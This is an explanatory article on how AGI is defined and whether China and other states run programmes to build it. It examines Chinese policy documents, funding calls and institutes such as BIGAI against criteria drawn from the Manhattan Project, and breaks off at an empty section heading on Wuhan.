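# State programmes for general AI in China, Russia and other countries outside the United States and United Kingdom

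## What counts as a state programme for general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at most cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI such as DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go but can do nothing else. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science policy at Georgetown University, told Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s. They said his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能).

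The Chinese and Russian governments have written general AI into official plans, though the Russian government usually calls it "strong AI". Other governments fund large AI systems mainly to avoid depending on foreign ones. Commentators often describe these efforts as a race to AGI or compare them to the Manhattan Project. Whether those descriptions fit depends on what officials mean by general AI and what a state would do if it were really trying to build it.

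### Three things an official may mean

The most demanding everyday sense of general AI is human-level ability across most tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes this sense measurable. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It scores ten of the broad mental abilities that psychologists have identified over a century of studying how people's scores on different ability tests correlate, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. Physical skills and the specialised know-how of a trade do not count.

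The bar for "human-level" AI depends heavily on which humans are used for comparison. Researchers at Google DeepMind chose skilled adults. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises their scale, in which a general system is "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, gives a practical reason for such a choice, which is that employers rarely hire a random person for a job.

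A second, much weaker sense of "general AI" is AI that is not confined to one task. A model that translates, drafts letters and writes computer code counts even if a competent adult does each of those things better. An official may want this kind of AI because one system that many factories and ministries can adapt is cheaper than a hundred separate ones. Some readers take the Chinese term in this sense and translate it as "general-purpose AI", though Hannas and Chang told Kuo that Chinese writers use it interchangeably with "AGI".

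Another definition of general AI is AI that can replace most workers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, a system must complete work that somebody would pay for, without a person directing each step. A system could pass many tests of reasoning and still fall short, because jobs involve long chains of steps, unusual file formats and customers with their own preferences.

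### One system, three verdicts

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how much these senses differ. It easily meets the weak one. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it marks above zero in nine of their ten abilities, and full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

GPT-5 fails the human-level test with a total of 57%, compared with 27% for GPT-4, from 2023. Its shortfall is uneven across abilities, and it scored zero for long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep learning new things from recent experience. The total is a poor guide to how much work remains, because each ability counts for only a tenth of it, and a system that could never retain a new fact might still reach 90%.

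Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI systems on 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. GPT-5 met that standard on only 1.67% of projects.

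In 2025 a minister could therefore have cited the same model to tell parliament that general AI had arrived, that it was about halfway here, or that it had barely begun. The 57% and the 1.67% come from different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The freelance index also leaves out physical labour and work that needs direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not show that AI could take over a whole profession. A very low score is therefore stronger evidence against worker replacement than a high score would be for it.

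Newer systems score much higher on the same index. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, reached 15.8%. Some of that rise probably comes from a more generous set-up, as the testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 a project, against $30 in the original runs, and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work. The change is still large for less than a year, though more than four projects in five remain below professional standard.

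Disagreement over the term "AGI" has grown. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day look back on it as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

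ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI on unfamiliar puzzle games, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved the model's reasoning between moves, and 62.7% under the set-up that ARC Prize uses to compare companies. With OpenAI's software, Astra also needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

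In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that AI has already reached AGI against several families of definition and could confirm it under only one, which is based on task performance. He did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally should not carry much weight. His political argument that whoever defines AGI also decides when someone can announce success seems right, and it matters a lot for a government that reports on its own programme.

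Below, "AGI" means the human-level sense unless a passage specifies another.

### The technology in brief

Most of the systems in these disputes are large models. A large model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets these weights. To train a language model, engineers have it predict what comes next in huge amounts of text, and after each attempt an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Further training on worked problems and on ratings of its answers then makes the model more useful. Engineers don't program in skills such as translation or chemistry separately, which is why one model can do so many things. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

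Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run a model. In practice it means specialised chips, housed in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. A frontier model needs tens of thousands of these chips or more, and few companies can make the best ones. A state can count chips, ration them, or stop a rival from buying them, which is hard to do with ideas.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with enough compute can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. A country can therefore use a strong model without being able to train one. Publishing the weights does not share the training data or the engineers' experience, so the ability to make the next model may remain with the original developer.

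Embodied AI perceives and acts through a robotic or simulated body. Zhu Song-Chun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, has built a simulated child named Tong Tong. In remarks reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he says she began with toys on a table and moved on to a room, a family apartment and eventually a small town. Zhu calls her the first AGI agent and regards most company talk of AGI as fundraising.

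Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence needs a body. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports the view that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required, while *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises a definition by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, for leaving out physical tasks such as walking. The disagreement affects how to classify public spending on robotics, which is at most secondary to the pursuit of AGI on the first view but could be central to it on the second.

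### Five marks of a state programme

Governments mention AI in nearly every plan they publish, so a mention is little evidence of a programme to build AGI. Five features, taken together, distinguish such a programme from other plans.

The first criterion is a stated goal. Someone with the authority to commit the state has to name the capability in words specific enough to exclude ordinary AI. A professor's speech does not qualify, and an entry in a long list of promising technologies barely does. The second is a dedicated institution, which would have no reason to exist if the government dropped the goal. It needs earmarked money that officials cannot divert to ordinary AI projects such as smart traffic lights.

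Central control over people and compute is harder to fake. It means that someone can pull scientists and chips out of other projects, even ones their employers would rather continue. The last mark of a state programme is a milestone that a sceptical outsider could check.

Two historical efforts have all five. In the Manhattan Project, the United States built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (*liangdan yixing*), China worked to develop nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite between the 1950s and 1970. The Chinese word *dan* covers both bombs and missiles.

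| Mark | Manhattan Project | "Two Bombs, One Satellite" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | An atomic bomb before Germany had one, on President Roosevelt's secret approval | A decision by Mao Zedong and other leaders in 1955 to build nuclear weapons; missiles and a satellite followed |
| Dedicated institution | The Manhattan Engineer District, an army body that dates from August 1942 | A defence ministry academy for missiles and a separate ministry for the nuclear industry |
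| Earmarked money | About $2 billion by the end of 1945, hidden inside larger military budgets | Allocations through the state plan, with no public budget |
| Central control | General Leslie Groves could claim scarce materials ahead of most other war work; more than 120,000 people at the peak | From 1962 a special committee under Premier Zhou Enlai gave orders across ministries, the army and the Academy of Sciences |
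| Checkable milestone | The Trinity test explosion of 16 July 1945 | An atomic test in 1964, a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a satellite in orbit in 1970 |

Central control did not require state ownership. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Hanford was part of a state programme because the army decided what DuPont would build there and by when. Private AI companies could in principle work under the same arrangement, so their prominence in a country does not rule out a state programme. Anyone who claims that a country has such a programme needs to show that the state directs the work.

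The goal did not have to be public either. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the bomb only after he had become president. A government's silence therefore does not rule out such a project, and Geopolitechs says Chinese officials' caution about AGI leads some foreigners to wonder about a hidden "Manhattan Project–style" effort. But large projects leave traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American and British journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Official silence is weak evidence either way unless it comes with similar traces, which today would be leading researchers who stop publishing or large numbers of chips that no known customer is using.

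The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here, because AGI has no milestone as clear as a bomb test. American instruments detected China's 1964 nuclear test, so nobody had to take Beijing's word for it. Existing tests of AI miss part of the breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). A government can still set narrower targets that outsiders could check, such as a given score on a named test by a given year. A plan with such targets is more credible as an AGI programme than one that promises "breakthroughs".

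Planners of the atomic bomb programmes also had better evidence that their goal was achievable. By 1942 physicists had good theoretical grounds to expect that a bomb would work, and by the time China began its programme, three countries had built one. The Soviet Union also helped China until it withdrew its experts in 1960. Scientists who want a state to mobilise for AGI, including those in China who have proposed treating it as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", have no proven design to follow. They disagree about how to build AGI, and some disagree about what the goal should be.

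### Industrial policy and sovereign AI

Most government spending on AI goes to other kinds of policy, such as industrial policy, which aims at growth and productivity. Governments use subsidies, tax relief, training courses and public purchasing, and tend to set targets for diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms, public services and households. Companies decide what to build. Such a policy can be very large and centrally planned without aiming for human-level AI.

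A government that pursues sovereign AI wants models and data centres that it can build or run without foreign suppliers, perhaps because it fears sanctions or because foreign models handle its language badly. A domestic model well behind the frontier can fully meet this aim. A sovereign AI project has its own institutions, money and milestones, so it may show four of the five marks of a state programme for general AI and lack only the goal.

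The three differ in how their officials would react if a foreign company published the weights of a model that could do most human cognitive work. Officials in charge of industrial policy would welcome the model and help firms adopt it. Those in charge of sovereign AI would be only partly satisfied, since the model would run at home but its successor would still come from abroad. The head of an AGI programme would see that someone else had achieved the programme's goal first.

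Governments mix these aims, often in one document, and the same data centre can serve all of them. A chip purchase alone is therefore poor evidence of a government's aims. It is better evidence when combined with information about who may use the chips and which projects have to wait when there are too few.

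## What do Chinese state documents say about AGI?

Most of the debate over China's aims is about six central government documents. Three of them mention general AI (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), but none of the three sets a budget, deadline or test for it. City and provincial governments have used the term more freely, sometimes in the titles of plans, though mostly for work that other governments would call AI policy. Readers disagree over whether the term means AGI in these texts, so "general AI" is used below wherever the meaning is unclear.

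| Document | Issued by | General AI named? | What its figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan, July 2017 | State Council | Once | Size of the AI industry |
| Study session on AI, October 2018 | Politburo | No | No figures |
| Meeting on the economy, April 2023 | Politburo | Once | No figures for AI |
| Study session on AI, April 2025 | Politburo | No | No figures |
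| "AI+" Opinions, August 2025 | State Council | No | Use of smart devices and AI agents |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | National People's Congress, on the government's draft | Once | Many things, but not general AI |

### A research topic in 2017, a Politburo line in 2023

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation AI Development Plan. Ministries and provinces have to follow the council's plans. The numerical targets in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) are about industry. The core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion at the time) by 2030. The plan also called for China to be the "world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030.

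General AI comes up once, in a call for research on "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI, which Kyle Chan (2026) quotes in *Does China care about AGI?*. A professor can win a grant to study a topic like this, but nobody has to deliver it by a given year. The State Council named several kinds of AI in which it wanted major breakthroughs by 2030, including brain-inspired and swarm intelligence, but general AI was not among them.

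The fullest case for taking the 2017 plan more seriously is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from October 2025. It links this plan to an explicit policy goal, partly because the State Council also asked for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". That phrase is weak evidence, because generalisation in machine learning is the ability to handle examples that were not in the training data, and even a narrow program that reads X-rays needs it.

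This argument also relies on a Politburo study session held in October 2018. The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, holds such sessions several times a year. Typically an expert lectures, and then Xi Jinping gives a speech that officials treat as guidance. This time he urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones" of AI. The Jamestown Foundation acknowledges that he did not mention general AI, but argues that his remarks "presupposed AGI ambitions". The remarks are also consistent with narrower aims, such as better chips and less foreign software.

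The Politburo first mentioned general AI in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. At a regular meeting on the economy, it told officials to take the development of general AI seriously, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and guard against risks. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, includes the suggestion that the leaders may mostly have meant language models. The meeting's readout included no funding or deadline, but a line in a Politburo readout carries more political weight than a ministry's plan because officials search these texts for priorities.

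*People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, then explained the term, which it treats as another name for strong AI. It said that specialised AI does one kind of task, while general AI can apply what it knows to unfamiliar cases "in a human-like way" and solve new problems creatively. Chan takes this contrast as a sign that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI. But the passage he translates describes something more ambitious, since a product could be adaptable without reasoning like a person. However, the article's example is a system that combines text, images and speech, which several companies were already building in 2023. The passage does not require such a system to match a competent adult at most tasks.

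### Local governments and the general AI label

In May 2023, Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI. It offered pooled compute, open training datasets and research funding for large models, and encouraged their use in medicine, finance and other fields. Chan finds that the document uses "general AI" almost interchangeably with "AI", which is true of most of the measures.

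In the Jamestown Foundation's translation, the city also wanted researchers to work on "exploring new paths toward AGI" through embodied and brain-inspired systems. City officials were therefore already treating new routes to general AI as separate from work on large-model algorithms. National planners used nearly the same phrase three years later.

Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, had an action plan for general AI from 2023 to 2025. The provincial government co-hosted a national competition tied to the plan, with more than 300 project teams. Some winners could get subsidies worth millions of dollars if they set up in the province. Inner Mongolia, home to one of the country's main data-centre clusters, held its own contest for over 120 companies. Both contests had "application" in their names, and both look like ordinary ways for a province to attract business.

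In an April 2025 notice, Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission came closer to a research agenda by dividing general AI into embodied, scientific, spatial, swarm and brain-inspired intelligence. The list still mixes general and narrow AI, since "scientific intelligence" usually means AI for fields such as chemistry and biology, where narrow systems already do well.

### The "AI+" targets

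Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI again in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that many observers saw as close to the American frontier. He called AI a "strategic technology", asked for advances in basic theory and urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He again did not mention general AI. The Jamestown Foundation calls the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, but it is hard to tell from the speech whether Xi endorsed it at all. Secrecy probably doesn't explain why he left the term out, since the Politburo had used it openly two years earlier.

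In August 2025 the State Council issued its Opinions on the "AI+" initiative. "Opinions" of this kind are instructions to ministries and provincial governments. The Jamestown Foundation claims that the Opinions "codified AGI-linked targets", but Chan writes that the initiative does not directly refer to AGI.

The text supports Chan. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Hannas and Chang work, does not mention general AI in its goals or its six fields of application. The passage on models, where general AI would most naturally appear, does not mention it either. There the State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration" and new model architectures. The closing parts cover funding, legislation and security reviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus”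 Policy*.

The targets measure how widely AI is used. Smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, should have a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI phones, home appliances and wearables. Officials could meet the 90% target with today's models if enough people bought these devices. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and smart society.

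The Jamestown Foundation connects these targets to AGI by treating agents and large models as "applied AGI". It also changes the wording of one passage, writing that the State Council wants "AI-native enterprises" with "operating logics rooted in general intelligence". In CSET's translation, the logic of these firms is "based on AI".

The foundation makes a similar mistake about a June 2025 meeting at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Officials there discussed general-purpose large models (*tongyong da moxing*), from which the foundation concluded that AGI was now part of "the operating system of national industrial strategy". Its broader argument, that deployment and frontier research support each other, is more plausible. The State Council did ask for better AI chips and for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, which anyone trying to build AGI would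 want, but so would any large cloud company.

### One sentence in the 15th Five-Year Plan

General AI returned to a national plan in March 2026, in the 15th Five-Year Plan. The five-year plan ranks above the other plans that the Chinese state issues. The Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the government drafts an outline, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, votes on it. NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026) is the version that delegates received. It includes a notice that the text published after the vote by Xinhua, the state news agency, takes precedence.

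China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030) includes the phrase 探索通用人工智能发展路径, literally "explore development paths for general AI". The phrase ends a sentence encouraging work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, in a chapter on compute, algorithms and data. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English version from an EU project on Chinese law, has "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", but "actively" is not in the Chinese. The next sentence of the plan promotes general-purpose large models alongside models for particular industries.

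The plan attaches no budget, date or responsible ministry to the phrase, though it does set numbers for other technologies, such as 500,000 base stations for an upgraded form of 5G. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, calls the plan as a whole "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments.

In a second passage, which most commentators overlook, the planners undertake to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". "Build" is stronger than "explore", but this passage has no date either, and it appears in a box on frontier science, in the entry on brain science, next to treatments for brain diseases. The same box has a separate entry for AI, which covers chips, software and algorithms but not general AI.

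A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* argues that the plan's mention of AGI will commit state resources in a way the 2017 document did not, because the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on the priorities in five-year plans. This is a good reason to take the plan's numerical targets seriously, but it applies less to the phrase about AGI, which gives provincial leaders nothing to measure.

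Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, notes that the 2026 Government Work Report, which sets out the government's tasks for the year, doesn't mention AGI at all. She infers that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal, worth some researchers' time but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. That seems the most natural reading of the two documents together.

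### Follow-up since March 2026

As of early October 2026, no central ministry appears to have published a programme to put the sentence into effect. There are far more official documents on "AI+". Even before the plan, MIIT and other central bodies had issued detailed opinions on AI in manufacturing, with targets such as 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. In August, the industry newspaper China Electronics News (2026) discussed what the Five-Year Plan and the Work Report required, concentrating on deepening "AI+" and on commercial use.

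On 31 July 2026, Chongqing, a municipality of more than 30 million people in south-west China, issued an AI plan for the rest of the decade. Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats almost exactly the national wording on exploring technical paths to general AI, and puts general AI theory first in a list of research priorities.

Unlike the national planners, they also described the technology they wanted. In a passage on the city's own general AI institute, they asked for technology that can generalise across domains, learn and evolve by itself, and make decisions driven by values. They covered general-purpose large models in a different chapter, as tools for companies and public bodies.

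The Chongqing plan has a table of 13 indicators, none of which measures general AI. The plan aims to raise available compute from 30,000 to 150,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) and the number of high-quality datasets from 85 to 5,000. Chinese planners mark each indicator as binding or expected. The only two binding indicators in this table are a limit on illegal information in training data and a pass rate for the content that models generate.

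By contrast, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), issued within four months of the State Council's "AI+" Opinions, set a target of 70% adoption by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and 80% by 2027. Local officials can clearly compete over a national target when there is one.

### Does the term mean AGI?

Hannas and Chang have the broadest evidence for equating the two terms. They told Kuo that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents, and that writers often put "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term. This is convincing evidence that many Chinese authors mean AGI when they use the term, but weaker evidence about any particular official text. The sentence in the Five-Year Plan does not have "AGI" in brackets.

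CSET is inconsistent in how it translates the Chinese term for AGI. A translator's note in its *Song-Chun Zhu* favours "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers "usually" mean broadly capable AI rather than AI that resembles human cognition. The choice is odd here because Zhu, who built the simulated child Tong Tong, does want human-like cognition. CSET's *Summary of “China’s Cognitive AI Research”* uses "General Purpose AI" in its title and "artificial general intelligence" in its first sentence.

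Some official and industry sources clearly use "general AI" to mean something looser than AGI. In its slides, CCID (2025), a research institute under MIIT, measures the "general AI industry" by the market for large models. China Electronics News (2024) reported that AI had already entered a stage of general AI "represented by large models", so it was not using the term for human-level ability. These exceptions to Hannas and Chang's rule come from the part of the state that deals with industry.

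Chan's reading fits these texts and most of Beijing's measures well. The 2017 phrase about "data-driven" models and theories of general AI is too short to settle the matter. It could mean a mathematical basis for human-level intelligence, or just methods that work on many kinds of problem. Most AI systems in 2017 did only one thing, so developing such methods would have been a substantial research goal in itself.

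The 2026 sentence fits his reading less well, but he published his essay in February 2026, a month before the plan came out. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian accepts the general-purpose reading for 2017 but argues that it doesn't fit the 2026 plan, because the planners name general AI and general-purpose large models separately. In DigiChina's collection of expert views, Paul Triolo reads the same words as a reference to AGI, while Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose" AI.

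Qian's argument is partly right. The planners must have meant something beyond general-purpose large models, because China already had many of those by March 2026 and the planners would hardly need to explore a path to something they promote in the next sentence. But they did not necessarily mean human-level AGI.

Chongqing's description is the best available clue to what officials had in mind. It is demanding in some ways, since it describes a system that keeps learning by itself, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' test. But the description doesn't compare the system with people, and the city wants to use the technology in emergency services, medicine, schools and transport. The same plan mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng* chips, which could be chips for AGI or general-purpose AI chips. Officials seem to want AI that is more general and more independent than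 today's models, without having decided how capable it must be. Beijing's measures drew a similar distinction in 2023, so the change is less sudden than Qian's contrast between 2017 and 2026 implies.

Even a perfect translation would leave the goal vague, because English speakers do not agree on what AGI means either.

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The same six Chinese characters appear in the State Council's 2017 plan, which was also consequential, so the claim holds only if their meaning has changed since then, as Qian thinks. Their place in the plan is new, because the 2017 plan treated general AI as a subject for mathematical research, while the 2026 plan treats it as a direction for developing the technology itself.

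## Which Chinese institutions work on AGI, and how does the state direct them?

The 15th Five-Year Plan does not assign general AI to any ministry, but several state institutes were working on it long before the plan. One is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which Zhu Song-Chun founded in 2020 after 28 years in the United States. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, no other Chinese lab so openly treats AGI as its sole mission. The other institutes combine general AI with ordinary work on large models, robots or software, so it is hard to tell how much of their effort goes into AGI.

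| Institution | Start | Main public backers | Leadership | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute of Automation, Beijing | 1956 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Xu Bo was director when its Wuhan project began | Zidong Taichu, a large model for text, images and sound |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 2018 | Science ministry, Beijing city government | Wang Zhongyuan became director in 2024 | Large models, embodied AI |
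| BIGAI | 2020 | Beijing city government, science and education ministries | Zhu Song-Chun | "General agents" such as Tong Tong |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2020 | Shanghai city government | Zhou Bowen became director in 2024 | Open-weight models, AI for science |
| Wuhan AI Research | 2021 | Institute of Automation | Wang Jinqiao | Zidong Taichu and its uses |
| Peking University Wuhan Institute for AI | 2022 | Peking University | Wu Zhiqiang, with Zhu as chief scientist | A "large-scale social simulator" |
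| Chongqing's general AI institute | No date in the city's plan | Chongqing city government | No name in the city's plan | Agents, robot "brains", social simulation |

### The institutes

BIGAI is a non-profit "new-type research institution", a form that lets a local government pay for a laboratory without making it part of a university or ministry. In its 2026 brochure, BIGAI says that Beijing's Party committee and city government guide it, and that the city's science commission and two national ministries support it.

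The institute's size is uncertain. CSET reports that it has about 30 leading scientists with degrees from top American and British universities, and premises with room for 1,000 staff. BIGAI's brochure gives no staff total or budget, but it lists the sums that associated companies say they have raised, including more than 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) for one called DMAI. These sums don't show how much the city pays for the institute.

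State support is easier to see in the supply of students. In 2021 Zhu set up special undergraduate classes in general AI at Peking and Tsinghua, the country's two most prestigious universities. In 2023 the Ministry of Education backed a joint doctoral programme. Each student has one supervisor at a university and another at BIGAI, and works on a problem connected to the institute's projects. The ministry also controls how many doctoral students universities may admit, so its backing is valuable help that would not appear in any AI budget.

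BAAI is two years older than BIGAI and committed early to very large models, which Zhu rejects as the main route to AGI. In 2021 its researchers announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters (weights), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Private companies, some with the help of its former researchers, have since overtaken it in large models. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the Intern family of open-weight models. Both institutions would still have plenty of other work if the government stopped pursuing general AI, so they are weak examples of a dedicated institution. BIGAI is a much better example, although it also markets itself as a supplier of ordinary AI. Its brochure lists uses in more than 20 industries, including a learning service for 1.48 million China Telecom users.

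The Institute of Automation belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a national research organisation with more than a hundred institutes. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) treats the institute and the academy's university as one of China's two largest state-funded groups in AGI research, the other being BIGAI, Peking University and Tsinghua. The academy also uses the term AGI for more routine work. According to the Jamestown Foundation, its Institute of Software opened an "AGI High-Performance Software Innovation Center" in 2024 to study how large models work and how to run software on many processors at once.

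Chongqing's institute looks like an offshoot of Zhu's network, although the city's plan does not mention him. The city bases the institute's work on a platform for evolving agents, a large social simulator and a "brain" for robots, all similar to BIGAI projects. Its training scheme repeats BIGAI's slogan *tongshi, tongzhi, tongyong* (roughly general knowledge, general intelligence and general use). A company in BIGAI's brochure is also building a platform for one-person businesses on an AI model from Chongqing, and the city wants its institute to foster such businesses. Another company in the brochure is developing a chip specifically for "AGI", written in Latin letters, which makes it more likely that Chongqing's planners meant AGI chips by *tongyong rengong zhineng* chips.

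The city's development and reform commission, its economic planning body, drafted the plan. In *四大方向 加快建设AI创新应用高地* (2026), the commission's deputy director, Yuan Yao, presents the institute as a driver of local growth, together with an AI college and an industrial district called the AI Bay.

### Grants, compute and prizes

The National Natural Science Foundation of China funds much of the country's basic research. One of its programmes publishes a yearly list of research topics eligible for grants. Hannas and colleagues call the 2025 list an "AGI Guide", but this name is misleading because the programme's title refers only to "explainable and generalisable" next-generation AI methods.

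Parts of the 2025 guide came close to AGI research. Hannas and colleagues quote passages on "humanlike" learning and point to a section on brain-inspired AI. But the 2026 edition, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), has eleven topics, seven of which apply AI to science, medicine or engineering, including fusion reactors and aircraft engines. It has no topic on brain-inspired AI and does not use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng* (general artificial intelligence).

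The topic closest to AGI is a "world model", a system that predicts how its surroundings will change, for use by "general agents" that act on their own over long periods. The model must generate at least 180 seconds of continuous interactive video and may break key physical rules, such as conservation of energy, in no more than 5% of cases. Agents that use it must succeed at least 85% of the time in tasks such as handling objects and navigating. An outsider could check these targets, but they cover only one possible component of AGI, and a narrow system could meet them.

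The foundation expects to award about five grants of 2 million yuan and about four of 3–5 million, each for three years, for a total of 22–30 million yuan (roughly $3–4 million) in direct costs. Another topic in the guide requires researchers to train a new type of neural network on at least 30 billion tokens (fragments of words), while frontier developers use trillions. Grants this small pay for theory and prototypes, and the winners would need someone else's compute to test an idea at full scale.

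The National Science and Technology Major Program on next-generation AI is closer to a central instrument. The program office's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南* (2026) gives the program's overall aim as world-leading AI theory, technology and applications, including in defence. The first call of 2026 has six two-year tasks, the first of which is on agents that form hypotheses and design experiments. Officials want the results to favour open source and domestic technology, and encourage cities and companies to contribute.

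The call is public, since NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on "Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) advertised it to staff at the Chinese campus of an American university. But the call's title specifies "public projects", which leaves open whether the programme also has projects that are not public.

The state also supports researchers and companies through computing centres. China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity at the end of June 2026 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), according to an industry ministry official in Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). The AGI institutes can use only a small part of this national total. Chongqing offers vouchers that cover part of a user's compute bill without dictating the research topic, and it hopes for national funds to extend the scheme.

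Competitions such as those in Anhui and Inner Mongolia give officials even less control, because an established institute has little reason to change its research for a prize meant to attract companies.

### Who is in charge?

The Party calls this coordination the "new national system", under which state bodies, laboratories and firms work together on chosen technologies. According to the Jamestown Foundation, the state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and it expects companies to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

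BIGAI applies the same term to its own organisation. University professors and their students explore ideas, BIGAI engineers combine them into one system, and joint laboratories with large companies put the results to use. This division of labour is a sensible way to run a big research project, but it doesn't require anyone in government to give orders.

Control over the institutes is divided. Beijing's city government guides BIGAI, but the Ministry of Science and Technology approved the state key laboratory that BIGAI has run with Peking University since 2023. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has its own leadership and reports to the State Council. In Chongqing, economic planners set the institute's tasks. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees AI in factories.

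The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the Party created in 2023, probably coordinates the whole field, if any body does. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026) describes the foundation as working under the commission's leadership, and the science ministry acts as the commission's office. The commission publishes little about its work. No public document shows it moving scientists between AGI institutes or redirecting chips from lower-priority work, as General Groves could redirect scarce materials in the Manhattan Project.

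Some of the overlap may be deliberate. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, then a vice minister of science and technology, called for China to explore several paths to general AI. A government that doesn't know which approach will work has good reason to fund rivals. But the overlap would also result if cities and universities pursued their own interests, and it is hard to tell from the available documents which explanation is better.

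### Wuhan, from industrial platform to simulated city

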